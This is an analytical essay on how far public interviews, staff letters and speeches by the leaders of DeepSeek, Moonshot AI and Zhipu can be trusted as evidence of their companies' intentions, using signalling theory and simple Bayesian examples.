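# Reading Chinese AI founders' interviews and speeches as evidence of intent

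## The founders, the labs and what counts as evidence of intent

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu are Chinese companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. All three have released models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. Their leaders all say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, though speakers differ on exactly what qualifies. To work out what these companies will do next, governments, investors and researchers outside China often start with what the companies' leaders have told journalists, officials, staff and shareholders. How reliable these statements are as evidence of intent depends on who spoke, who was listening, and what the speaker stood to lose by saying something untrue.

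### The founders and their companies

Liang Wenfeng is the founder and chief executive of DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou. He had earlier built High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. High-Flyer was DeepSeek's only funder in its first years, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated English translation of Liang's July 2024 interview. DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan (US$7.4 billion), including some 20 billion from Liang himself, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. A second round later that year raised nearly $16 billion from investors that included powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Liang seldom speaks in public. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on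 Chinese innovation*, a reprint of a January 2025 Reuters profile, counts two press interviews up to then, both with the Chinese outlet Waves.

Yang Zhilin is a founder and the chief executive of Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi chatbot. He graduated from Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, according to Combs (2026) in *Who is Zhilin Yang?*, and worked at Google Brain and Meta AI before starting Moonshot in 2023. Venture capital funds the company, and its backers include Alibaba and Tencent. It was valued at $4.3 billion at the end of 2025, according to 李 (2026) in *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍*, a report in China's National Business Daily. By late July 2026 its value had reached $35 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the figure in Singapore dollars. Yang speaks publicly more than Liang. He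 gives long interviews, writes letters to staff that reach the press, and appears on stage, most recently at a Hong Kong investment summit on 2 November 2026, where he talked with the venture investor Neil Shen, according to 李 (2026) in *Kimi杨植麟现身香港 对谈红杉资本沈南鹏*.

Zhang Peng is chief executive of Zhipu, which grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University and has traded in Hong Kong since 8 January 2026. Its market value passed HK$1 trillion in June (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*). By early September it was down to about half that, according to figures in a column on a Chinese financial site (许, 2026, *牛来登顶、MaaS放量、AGI远征*). Because Zhipu is listed, it holds results calls, which give its management more regular occasions to speak than Liang or Yang have. Zhang has also talked at length with Fang Sanwen, the founder of the investor platform Xueqiu.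 *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, from Geopolitechs, gives that conversation in English.

Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, also speaks for Zhipu, and the Chinese press usually reserves the title of founder for him. In July 2026 Tang sent out a letter announcing a "Touch High" plan, which puts AGI research ahead of short-term revenue; TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) summarises the letter in English. That same weekend, while Beijing was weighing limits on foreign access to China's best open models, Tang argued in public that AI security comes from openness (Popa, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, 2026). Zhang told Fang that AGI is probably achievable if it is defined reasonably, for example as average human performance across many abilities. In his letter, Tang treats anything short of the summit as failure.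 Given these differences, neither man's views should be reported simply as Zhipu's.

### Why outsiders lean on their words

The simplest reason for relying on founders' interviews is that little else is available. DeepSeek has not disclosed the size of its second funding round, so Yicai Global worked out the list of investors from company registration records for *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' request for an interview for its January 2025 profile, and the reporters took Liang's beliefs about open source and AGI from his two interviews with Waves. Other writers have done the same, so five articles that quote the same remark by Liang may well all draw on one interview.

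A founder's aims also matter more when the founder controls the company than when a board or partners could overrule the chief executive. Jiang's sources said that by leading DeepSeek's first funding round, Liang made sure he would keep control of the company after outsiders bought in. Popa's report shows a limit to this argument. If Beijing restricts foreign access to open models, no founder's preference for openness will decide whether foreigners can use them.

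In foreign policy, a government's actions are not enough to establish its intentions, because the same act can come from opposite motives. The Japan Times' *Decoding intentions behind AI* (2023) gives the example of a government that evacuates civilians as a precaution but appears to its neighbour to be preparing for war. Governments state their intentions to clear up such doubts, but the statement may not get through, may be ambiguous, or may not be believed.

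### Intent, capability and forecast

Intent is what a speaker plans to do and would choose if free to do so. It differs from capability, which is what the speaker is able to do, and from a forecast, which is what the speaker expects to happen. A commitment is narrower than an intent. It is a statement of what the speaker will do, so others can later catch the speaker breaking it.

Liang's July 2024 interview, as translated by ChinaTalk, contains all of these. He said DeepSeek's goal was AGI, which is a statement of intent. Asked whether the company would follow OpenAI and the French company Mistral in withholding its models, he answered, "We will not change to closed source," which is a commitment. He said DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in the short term, which is a hedged plan. He said the company's problem was American bans on advanced chips, not money, which is a statement about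 capability. He guessed that AGI might take two, five or ten years, which is a loose forecast.

Mixing these up leads to false conclusions. In a February 2024 interview, available in English in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, Yang was confident that within a year Moonshot would be able to train a model using a total of 10^26 computing operations. If the company had fallen short, that would have been good evidence about its chips and cash but very little evidence about what Yang wanted. It can also be unclear what a founder intends. AGI has been Zhang's long-term goal since Zhipu's first day, but he says the word has no authoritative definition, and the Chinese term adds another ambiguity.

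Three questions apply to any statement by a founder. Did the person say it? Did they mean it? Does it predict what they do?

Even when an interview is well attested, its English versions can leave it unclear what the founder said. ChinaTalk has Liang speaking of a "cultural attraction" in open source, while Reuters has him speaking of "soft power", which sounds like statecraft to an English reader. Whether a founder meant a statement and whether it predicts what the lab will do are separate questions. A sincere founder may run out of chips, or run into a regulator, and do something else. One who praises openness only to win over developers may still keep the models open, because so many developers come to depend on them that closing them would do the lab too much harm.

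### Cheap talk and costly signals

Nobody can observe intent directly. *Notes on signaling theory*, a course text from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists how likely someone is to act a particular way in future among the hidden qualities that people must judge from visible indicators. Some indicators are easier to fake than others. Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make falsely without losing anything. A costly signal is an act or statement that would leave someone who did not mean it much worse off.

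The distinction goes back to the political scientist Robert Jervis and *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which combined Erving Goffman's sociology of self-presentation with Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining. Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* that Jervis separated signals, which an actor can send "on the cheap", from indices, which are too costly to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. The terms have since shifted, which can be confusing, and what writers now call a costly signal is close to what Jervis called an index.

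Liang's investment of 20 billion yuan in DeepSeek is weaker evidence of devotion to AGI than it appears, because it would have cost a founder who cared only about money less than the sum suggests. Yicai Global puts DeepSeek's value after the second round at about 615.5 billion yuan, and cites earlier reports that the round raised about 105.5 billion. These figures imply a value of about 510 billion before the new money, against 400 billion in June, so Liang's investment had gained about a quarter on paper in a few months. It had also bought him control, which a founder with any motive would want. The investment is good evidence that Liang believed in the company and wanted to keep running it.

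Indices become less reliable when people know that others are watching them, and Jervis also studied how they are manipulated. Letters to staff are an example, because outsiders tend to read them as more candid than interviews. Tang's letter, as published in 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026), is addressed to everyone at Zhipu and to partners who care about the future of AI. It is dated 11 July, three days after the first block of locked-up Zhipu shares became free to trade, so the likely readers of this "internal" letter included investors.

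People change what they say depending on who is listening, which is called the audience effect, and Yang has been frank about it. When his interviewers asked whether an AI company should present itself as pursuing AGI or as making a hugely popular app, he began, "The way a company tells its story depends on investors' mindsets." He then said that for Moonshot both were goals in their own right. That may be true, but his remark about investors is a reason to want other evidence for it.

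Talk can still be evidence of intent. In the model of bargaining between states in Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threat conveys information even when it is only words, because it risks a breach in the wider relationship, which a state with little resolve has reason to avoid. A founder who tells investors that revenue comes second runs a similar risk, since those who want revenue may walk away. The parallel is weaker when money is plentiful. DeepSeek roughly doubled the target for its second round because demand was so strong, and a founder in that position can risk putting some investors off. But private remarks can still disrupt fundraising if they become public. DeepSeek suspended the same round for a time in July 2026 after Liang's remarks at the leaked investor meeting went viral, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments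 go viral*.

An illustrative example, with invented figures, gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a founder has a certain intent, such as keeping future models open, and that the founder lacks it. Suppose that 90% of founders who have the intent make a certain statement, and that 70% of those who lack it make the same statement, because customers and recruits like to hear it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the intent once the reader has heard the statement:

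(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.56

The statement has moved the reader from 50% to 56%. Now take an act that 60% of founders with the intent perform and only 10% of those without it:

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86

The act is far better evidence than the statement, even though fewer sincere founders perform it. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of sincere to insincere founders who do each, which is 9 to 7 for the statement and 6 to 1 for the act.

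When nearly all founders make a statement, a founder's silence is stronger evidence than the statement itself. On these figures, the probability of intent falls from 50% to 25% for a founder who never makes it. Repetition adds almost no evidence, because a founder willing to say something once without meaning it would be willing to say it again. A reader who treated five repeats as five independent pieces of evidence would mistakenly raise the probability to 78%.

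### Scoring a statement

Observers also differ over which indicators they find credible. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organisational interests shape that choice, so a country's leaders and its intelligence services can read the same adversary differently. Someone who already trusts or distrusts a founder can easily find a quotation to support that view. The remedy is to decide what will count as evidence before looking at the outcome.

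The assessment of each statement starts with a record of its date, audience, wording, time horizon and any conditions the speaker attached. The statement then gets one of four verdicts: kept, broken, overtaken by changed conditions, or not yet testable. Some condition has always changed, so "overtaken" applies only where the speaker named the condition at the time or the change was outside the company's control. A failed forecast counts as a mistake, never as a broken promise. Where a speaker says only "the short term", a year is a fair reading.

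Two remarks about money, both with that phrase in them, show the rule at work.

| | Liang on outside funding | Yang on a stock-market listing |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2024 | December 2025 |
| Audience | Readers of Waves | Moonshot's staff, in a letter that reached the press |
| Wording | No financing plans in the short term | In no hurry to list in the short term; listing is not an aim |
| Conditions | None | Private investors can supply more than the stock market |
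| Horizon | One year, as read here | One year, as read here |
| Later conduct | First outside round in June 2026 | Confidential Hong Kong filing, reported in September 2026 |
| Verdict | Kept | Broken |

The verdict on Yang rests on a filing known from a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, which Osawa relayed in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. The condition Yang had named was the supply of private money, which had not dried up. In July Moonshot raised $3.5 billion after seeking $1 billion to $2 billion. A defender of Yang could cite the company's need for cash, which Ruberry (2026) points to in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, as a changed condition, but it is not the one Yang named. Still, he departed from a plan, and companies often change plans, so the entry is weak evidence about his honesty.

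Liang's "kept" is also weak evidence, because his remark was vague enough to keep easily. But his refusal to go closed source, in the same interview, had no condition or end date, so a single closed flagship model would break it.

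## Long interviews in the Chinese technology press

Liang refused to go closed source, and Yang expressed confidence about training with 10^26 operations, in long interviews with Chinese outlets. Many of the founders' other remarks that circulate in English come from such interviews too. They usually open with an admiring introduction, followed by pages of questions and answers. The outlets published them in Chinese under their own names, so there is little doubt that the founders took part. ChinaTalk translated Liang's second interview and one of Yang's, but the English wording below comes from unofficial translations for Liang's first interview, Yang's other 2024 conversations and a magazine article about life inside Moonshot.

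### How the interviews are made

Some of the interviewers are reporters and others are investors. Liang gave both of his interviews to Yu Lili of Waves (暗涌), a brand of the business-news company 36Kr. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Yu (2023) presented the earlier one as Liang's first public interview after more than a decade in business, but did not explain how Waves had arranged it.

Yang's interview of 21 February 2024 was a two-hour conversation with Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese outlet that covers technology companies. One of the three interviewers, whom ChinaTalk lists only as Guangmi, is apparently Li Guangmi, the founder of the venture capital firm Shixiang. Yang's first podcast appearance, which AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder* summarises, was with Cao Xi, a partner at the investment firm Monolith. Monolith's Chinese name is Lisi (砺思), so it is probably the "Lishi Capital" that Tencent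 News named among the investors in Moonshot's February 2024 funding round. Investors can ask sharper technical questions than many reporters, but those who own part of a company, or would like to, have little reason to press its founder on a weak point.

Zhang Xiaojun, who interviewed Yang for Tencent News later that February, was more open than most about the conditions of the interview. It took place while Moonshot was raising its third round, and the company declined to comment on the deal. Zhang Xiaojun called the published text a full transcript but said it had "textual optimizations" to make it easier to read. Tencent, which owns the outlet, is one of Moonshot's backers, though Zhang Xiaojun did not name it as an investor in that round.

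Companies also invite reporters in groups. In November 2024 Moonshot held a press session to launch a mathematics model called k0-math, and the technology outlet APPSO published part of the exchange with Yang.

None of these interviewers states whether the founder saw the text before publication. In an article on Moonshot for the magazine Renwu (人物), however, Liu Mo (2026) told readers that nobody would edit the piece and that the company was not paying for it. A writer has reason to mention this only if readers might otherwise suspect the opposite, so it is prudent to assume that a company may have checked the other interviews. Checking would make the wording better evidence of what the founder was prepared to stand by, but worse evidence of what he says when off guard.

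The outlet gets a rare exclusive, which gives it an interest in the founder seeming remarkable. Waves introduced Liang in 2024 as a technological idealist who puts right and wrong before profit and loss. It also recalled the motto about insane ambition and insane sincerity from its 2023 article and said Liang had since acted on it. This praised Liang and also made the earlier article look far-sighted. Reporters gain contacts too. Zhang Xiaojun's article ends by inviting readers to get in touch and give their company and position.

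These interviews appeal to founders because they offer a long and mostly friendly hearing, but the interviewer sometimes supplies the best lines. Yu asked Liang whether he thought he was doing something mad, and Liang replied that he did not know. When Liang mentioned programmers who contribute to open source after a tiring day, Yu suggested that they found a "spiritual reward" in it, and Liang agreed, comparing it to a 50-kilometre hike. But Liang himself brought up curiosity when asked an open question about why DeepSeek did research. A theme that a founder raises himself is better evidence of what is on his mind than one he accepts from the interviewer.

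The choice of questions also limits what a reader can infer from a founder's silence. Yu did not ask Liang about AI safety in 2023. Zhang Xiaojun did ask Yang, who took the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings as a sign that Hinton was confident the technology would keep improving. Asked what he would do to protect humanity if he ended up running an AI empire, Yang said it was too early to think about that, but that Moonshot was willing to add safety measures. Liang's first interview and Yang's two from February 2024 include no questions about Chinese regulation. Fang Kecheng (2023), in *Using Podcasts to Speak a New Language*, describes cultural podcasts in China as a place for subjects that journalists cannot discuss directly. The technology interviews show little sign of serving that purpose, and a founder's silence about the state in them is not evidence of what he thinks of it.

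The main texts come from very different stages of the companies' development. The last column of the table is inferred from what each company needed at the time.

| Date | Text | The company at the time | Readers who mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Liang with Waves | Newly named, no model released | Recruits, possible funders |
| February 2024 | Yang with Overseas Unicorn and Tencent News | About 80 staff, one main product, raising money | Investors, recruits |
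| July 2024 | Liang with Waves | V2 model released, price war under way | Recruits, other researchers |
| 2025 | Yang with Zhang Xiaojun | Kimi K2 model released in July | Developers, recruits |
| Around January 2026 | Zhang Peng with Zhang Xiaojun | Listing in Hong Kong | Buyers of shares |
| March 2026 | Liu in Renwu | Over 300 staff, worth more than 120 billion yuan | Recruits, investors |

### Liang's two interviews with Waves

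In May 2023 DeepSeek was still mostly a plan. High-Flyer had announced in April that it would build large models, and had lent the new company some of its staff. Liang told Yu that DeepSeek would "do AGI" and leave applications to others. He also said he suspected that human thinking may be a language process, in which case a humanlike AI could grow out of language models, and that he wanted to find out whether this was true.

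Much of the conversation was about hiring. Liang said the company had been recruiting since the end of 2022 and still needed more people. Experience mattered less to him than ability, creativity and love of the work. He gave the example of High-Flyer's two main salespeople, of whom one had previously sold German machinery and the other had written software for a broker. High-Flyer filled its core technical jobs mainly with fresh graduates and people one or two years out of university. It set no performance targets, and it developed people by giving them important work and not interfering. These were the practices of a hedge fund. DeepSeek had barely begun to hire, so Liang was predicting that the same methods would work in a laboratory.

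Yu also told Liang that some people thought a fund talking about AI was just trying to draw attention to its other business. Liang replied that the fund no longer raised much money from the public. Asked how to tell believers in AI from speculators, he said believers were there before the boom and would be there after it, and were more likely to buy chips in bulk than to rent them for a short time.

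High-Flyer passes that test because it spent about 1 billion yuan on a cluster of some 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before ChatGPT and before anyone was interviewing Liang about language models. By his account, trading alone would have needed only a few cards. The purchase is better evidence of a long-standing interest in AI than anything he told Yu. It was also less risky than the price suggests. Liang described Nvidia's cards as hard currency and said the firm had sold its old ones second-hand without losing much.

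By July 2024, DeepSeek's rivals had reason to read what Liang said. Its V2 model, released that May, cost users about 1 yuan per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and larger companies had cut their own prices in response. Liang observed that Zhipu had reduced the price only of an entry-level product. He also predicted that two or three of the other six leading Chinese model start-ups might survive, a forecast that graduates choosing between job offers would have noticed.

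Liang's account of the company's purpose widened between 2023 and 2024. In 2023 he spoke about curiosity and the nature of intelligence, and mentioned China mainly as a place with plenty of good candidates. In 2024, in ChinaTalk's translation, he said that China should become a contributor to technology and stop freeriding. He argued that the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, and that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever. Waves encouraged this argument by asking about the belief that Americans invent and Chinese apply, but Liang had already raised it himself when asked why DeepSeek did only research.

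The change has at least two possible explanations. V2 contained original work, so Liang could now speak with some authority about originality, when such talk would have sounded hollow a year earlier. He also had a larger Chinese audience, to whom an argument about national contribution would appeal. We cannot tell from the two interviews how much each explanation matters. AGI and research came first in both, but the national argument became prominent only in the second.

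Liang's remarks on hiring changed much less. He told Waves that DeepSeek had no "wizards", that its staff were mostly new graduates, late-stage doctoral students and people a few years out of university, and that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. He credited the idea for the model's main innovation, a method called multi-head latent attention that reduces the memory a model needs, to a young researcher who had studied how earlier designs evolved. The company then formed a team that spent months making it work. Liang also said that publishing research and releasing models gives technical people a sense of accomplishment. These remarks describe how the lab works, but they would also have appealed to potential recruits.

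### Yang before and after K2

Yang has given journalists much more material than Liang has. In June 2026, Tech Buzz China's profile *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026) tagged him "media-rich" and listed six articles and two videos. Its profile of Liang, *LIANG Wenfeng (梁文锋)* (2026), listed one article and no videos.

Both of Yang's long interviews of early 2024 appeared while investors were deciding what Moonshot was worth. The round that Zhang Xiaojun described raised more than $1 billion and valued the company at about $2.5 billion. Moonshot then had about 80 employees and was known for Kimi, an assistant that could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at once. Yang recalled working out one night in early 2023, while in the United States, that he would have to raise at least $100 million within a few months. He thought a first round had been possible for only a single month. An investor reading this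 would have learned that Yang was quick and good at timing, and that delaying an investment in Moonshot might be a mistake.

Yang told Zhang Xiaojun that AGI was the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. He rejected the label "the Chinese OpenAI", saying he did not want to do "China's" anything, because a true AGI company would have to be global. His position differs from the national argument Liang made five months later, and it also suited a company with a consumer product and hopes of selling abroad.

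Yang called originality "tech vision". He told Overseas Unicorn that the head of an AGI company must make his own technical judgements, because a company that only repeats what others have proved will remain a follower. His example was Moonshot's early decision to concentrate on long texts. Rivals could check this claim about the company's past against its products, so it is more useful than a general remark about vision.

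Yang's remarks on staff resemble Liang's. He ranked learning above experience and said the best people must be able to "unlearn" earlier successes. Moonshot first hired what he called geniuses, people who could already train large models, and later added product and operations staff. He expected to keep the organisation small because AGI did not need many people. Both founders were competing for the same graduates, so their agreement that experience is overrated may reflect a shared belief or simply the market they were hiring in.

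Interviewers also asked both men about Zhu Xiaohu, a venture investor known for backing applications of AI over new models. Yang told Zhang Xiaojun that Zhu thought in terms of one or two years, while he himself was thinking about the next ten or twenty. Liang called Zhu logically consistent but better suited to companies that make money fast. Whether to build new models or applications was a standing argument in the Chinese technology press by 2024, so asking a founder about Zhu amounted to asking which side he was on. In the introduction to Yang's interview, Zhang had already placed him among the idealists and wondered whether a young scientist could survive in pragmatic China. The article needed an answer on the idealists' side, and a research-minded job candidate would have wanted to hear one too.

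Yang was under more pressure at the November 2024 press session. Moonshot was in the news over an arbitration case brought by investors in his previous company and over its retreat from overseas products. Asked about talent flowing back to large companies, he said that Moonshot had not lost any. According to the translator of APPSO's report, several people who had worked on the overseas products left that same month to start their own companies. Yang's answer could still be accurate in a narrow sense, since the question was about staff returning to large companies. But a job candidate would probably have taken him to mean that nobody important was leaving. He added that Moonshot had the fewest people of the large-model start-ups and the most chips per person, which was also likely to interest researchers.

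Zhang Xiaojun and Yang talked at length again in 2025, after Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July. AI Proem calls K2 China's first open-source model with a trillion parameters. Yang's audience now included developers abroad. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, which appears to draw on this conversation, quotes him on why Anthropic's Claude performed so well as an agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps, when its reasoning scores were less impressive. The newsletter presented his views to English readers as ten bets for start-up founders to copy. This framing makes his forecasts look more like statements of what Moonshot had decided to do.

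### Zhang Peng at the time of the listing

Zhang Xiaojun's conversation with Zhang Peng came out around the time of Zhipu's listing. Liang in 2023 and Yang in 2024 spoke for private companies and could be as vague about business as they liked. Zhang Peng spoke for a company that had just published a prospectus, and anyone buying the shares could compare his words with it. That makes it risky to invent things, but it also encourages safe answers that repeat what the lawyers have already approved.

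The prospectus shaped other interviews as well. When AI Proem asked a Zhipu employee named Zixuan about the company's mission, the interviewer started from the prospectus's description of the business as selling models as a service. Zixuan's reasons for joining were that Zhipu was a leading laboratory and offered a chance to work on overseas business, which made use of Zixuan's background at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This appeal differs from that of DeepSeek, which took pride in having no returnees on its team.

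Fang Sanwen's interview with Zhang Peng for Xueqiu shows how much an investor audience can change the conversation. Fang's first question, in the Geopolitechs translation, was "What is AI?", which someone applying for a research job would not need to ask. Zhang argued that no single company was likely to take the whole market while the technology was still changing quickly. He may well believe this, but the chief executive of a smaller competitor would have good reason to tell shareholders so even if he didn't.

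### A hundred hours inside Moonshot

The Renwu article, published on 31 March 2026, is based on observation as well as interviews. Moonshot let Liu spend 100 hours at the company, interview any willing employee, and attend any meeting that did not involve trade secrets. Liu interviewed about thirty people.

Its main advantage is that it records events a founder would probably not have volunteered. Liu describes a meeting on Christmas Eve 2024 at which about twenty young employees reported to the co-founders on advertising, publicity and growth. A marketing employee cried in front of more than thirty colleagues because her plan for the Lunar New Year, already revised six times, was still not good enough. The meeting ended at about four in the morning. Moonshot was then spending tens of millions of yuan a month on advertising. A month later DeepSeek became world-famous, and the plan no longer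 mattered. Moonshot's leaders narrowed the company's focus, and almost everyone Liu asked in 2026 said the model mattered most.

In a February 2024 interview, Yang said that Moonshot was not a company built for the sake of competing. In November, when reporters asked about ByteDance's rival chatbot, he said he did not want to focus too much on competition. But according to staff, a competitor's success changed the company's direction, and one member of the algorithm team told Liu that DeepSeek had in a way saved them. Yang may have sincerely held his view of competition as an ideal, but it was a poor guide to how the company would behave when a rival overtook it.

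Liu's reporting on hiring supports Yang's remarks about unlearning, with details that come from people other than Yang. More than half of the thirty employees had changed responsibilities several times. One had seen at least three experienced managers from big technology companies fail to settle in. A recruit who had led teams of nearly 1,000 people was told to expect to lead about two. Liu also found a critic, a former employee who had gone back to a large company and said that without goals set from above, some mornings you arrived at the office not knowing what to do.

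Moonshot still controlled much of what Liu could see. The exclusion of trade secrets probably kept Liu out of many of the discussions that would reveal most about the company's plans. Moonshot's one instruction was to "protect everyone", so Liu avoided questions that seemed too sensitive or likely to hurt people. The employees are identified only by English first names, which makes their accounts hard to check. Nobody refused to talk, which may mean that the staff felt free to speak, or that they understood the company wanted the article. Liu did not try to interview the co-founders and wrote that they dislike interviews, which is an odd description of Yang, who had done many.

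Liu's article is good evidence about working life at Moonshot and weaker evidence about its leaders' intentions. Its tone also needs discounting, because it compares the staff to a swarm of geniuses and ends with the company either ascending to godhood or collapsing. In a less enthusiastic column published in mid-April, *Kimi's problem is not with its competitors, but with its starting point*, Ermao remarked that a typical entrepreneur's halo was forming around Yang.

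### Whether early interviews are better evidence

Some readers trust a founder's earliest interviews most because few people were watching. Liang is the best case for this view. At the time of his first interview, in May 2023, his company had not released a model, and at the time of his second, in July 2024, he was still little known outside the field. ChinaTalk's translation of the second interview appeared months after the Chinese original. Liang had little reason to shape either interview for Washington or for the mass audience he gained in 2025.

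That audience read his words second-hand. In February 2025 the general-interest magazine Xinmin Weekly ran a feature on Liang built partly from his old answers. It combined his 2023 replies to two separate questions and presented them as his response to the cost of large models. In one, he said nobody could find a commercial reason for this kind of research. In the other, he compared an exciting project to a piano, which a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play it. In Yu's interview, the piano answer was about the computing cluster that High-Flyer had built before DeepSeek existed. The feature also mentioned that another outlet had asked DeepSeek's chatbot to play the journalist and write a question for Liang. The chatbot asked whether his low costs came from High-Flyer's early stock of cheap computing power rather than a technical breakthrough.

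A speaker may badly want to impress even a small audience. In 2023 Liang needed researchers, and he was an outsider known for running a hedge fund. Potential recruits could read in the interview that he had about 10,000 advanced chips, when no more than five companies in China had more than that. They could also read that he would fund research with no early product, hire people without experience and leave them alone to work. This would have appealed strongly to a graduate with good ideas and a thin CV. What Liang said about hiring therefore deserves less trust because it was early, when he had the most to gain from saying it.

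Liang's remarks about money suggest the opposite. He told Yu that he was talking to possible funders, that venture capitalists worried about backing research, and that basic research gives a poor return. A founder desperate for outside capital would have offered some commercial story. But High-Flyer was already funding the work, so Liang had little to lose by deterring a few investors, and the same words would have pleased the researchers he wanted. The remarks are good evidence that he did not need venture capital at the time, but only moderately strong evidence of his deeper motives.

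It is difficult to say how much the interviews helped with recruiting. According to Liu, by March 2025 candidates were asking Moonshot's recruiters why they should turn down an offer from DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's models were famous by then and probably attracted candidates more than the interviews did. Moonshot made more than 100 hires in a year through employees' friends and friends of friends, and a company with a network like that depends less on the press. DeepSeek was not yet well known in 2023, so an article in Waves probably helped it more.

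Liang also needed engineers at other companies to take DeepSeek seriously. In 2024 he described a future in which DeepSeek would concentrate on basic models and other companies would build their businesses on top of them. He could not safely exaggerate what V2 did, because rival teams could read the paper and test the model. Yang is surrounded by the same circle of experts. His undergraduate adviser at Tsinghua was Zhipu's Tang Jie, according to Tech Buzz China. Expert readers make a founder more careful about technical facts, but they can do little to check what he says about his reasons.

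Yang has a mixed record of following the plans he stated early on. He told Zhang Xiaojun that Moonshot did not build products for businesses and had chosen from the first day to serve consumers. Liu reports that the company later moved from consumers to enterprises and back. Yang had attached no condition to the statement, so it counts as broken. In the same month he said that Moonshot would stay lean, and on most readings he kept to that plan. Two years later its staff had grown from about 80 to just over 300, while its value had risen more than sixfold. The two statements were equally early and reached much the same readers, so no one in 2024 could have used the date or the audience to predict which would last.

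## Appearances before officials, peers and foreign audiences

Founders have less control over a public appearance than over a long interview. The host chooses the theme and the other speakers, and outsiders often depend on a broadcaster or a volunteer's transcript to learn what was said. Chinese AI founders have appeared before officials, other researchers and foreigners, and what they could safely say differed with each audience.

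### Officials and state media

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, Liang attended a symposium where Premier Li Qiang collected opinions on a draft of the government's annual work report. In pictures and video published by the state broadcaster CCTV, Liang's youth stood out among the grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates, according to the Reuters profile reprinted by Fidelity. No full text of his remarks appears to have come out.

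The symposium is good evidence that the government wanted to hear from Liang and wanted the public to know it, but it is almost no evidence about Liang himself. A founder would accept an invitation from the premier whether he shared the government's aims or was indifferent to them, because refusing would attract attention. Guests benefit mainly from attending, and one who later published his own account of the discussion would take a risk for little further benefit.

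There is a fuller record of what Yang told China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, in March 2026 at the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual state-backed technology event in Beijing. *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work* is an English news article with a few quotations, and it does not mention which language Yang used. On some subjects, its account of his views differs noticeably from what he had told Overseas Unicorn and Tencent News two years earlier.

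| Subject | Yang's interviews of February 2024 | China Daily, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's role | Did not want to do "China's" anything; a true AGI company has to be global | Chinese firms increasingly see themselves as driving structural change in AI |
| Talent | Wanted people who learn quickly and can "unlearn" earlier successes | Decades of Chinese schooling have produced many skilled workers at competitive cost |
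| Source of advantage | The company head's own technical judgement | Speed in building "token factories", meaning the capacity to generate AI output on a vast scale |

The audience may not explain all of this, since two years had passed and Moonshot had by then released K2 with open weights and won users abroad. The article also quotes Yang mainly on technical and commercial matters, while the passage on education is entirely the reporter's paraphrase. The one patriotic sentence in quotation marks, about openness giving China "a distinct edge over more closed ecosystems", has no "Yang said" attached and reads more like a journalist's summary than like speech. Yang may have said all of it, but the national theme is the part of the interview that is hardest to attribute to him with confidence, and the part that a state newspaper had most reason to emphasize.

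Some of what Yang said suited Moonshot at least as well as it suited officials. He predicted that tokens generated by AI agents could effectively become equivalent to GDP, and Moonshot sells tokens. He named energy costs and computing infrastructure as the decisive long-term factors, and government policy affects both.

Yang said that if open models match proprietary ones, open systems could come to dominate because more developers will build on them. He gave no date and did not promise that Moonshot's next model would be open, so the forecast is not yet testable.

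### Jack Ma's speech and the price of bluntness

The usual explanation for founders' caution is what happened to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who also controlled the payments company Ant Group. On 24 October 2020 Ma spoke at a financial conference in Shanghai attended by senior regulators. He said Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality, compared the international Basel rules on bank capital to an old people's club, and complained about officials who regulated the future with yesterday's methods. On 2 November regulators summoned him and Ant's top executives. The next day, two days before trading was to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which was due to raise at least $34 billion. Ma stayed out of public view until January 2021, and that April the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan.

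The speech may not have caused everything that followed. Regulators were already preparing tighter rules for online lending, and they published a draft on the day they summoned Ma. This hardly matters for other founders, who saw a very rich man criticise his regulators and lose a record share sale within two weeks, and could not know how much of it would have happened anyway.

Ma's mistake was also fairly specific. He attacked the officials whose approval his company would soon need. AI companies that want to list are in a similar position, since a mainland Chinese company selling shares in Hong Kong has to file with the securities regulator in Beijing. Nothing in the episode suggests that a founder would be punished for admitting that Chinese models are behind American ones. The precedent therefore helps explain why founders avoid talking about regulation, but it is a poor explanation for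 silence about technology or for their near-silence about the dangers of AGI.

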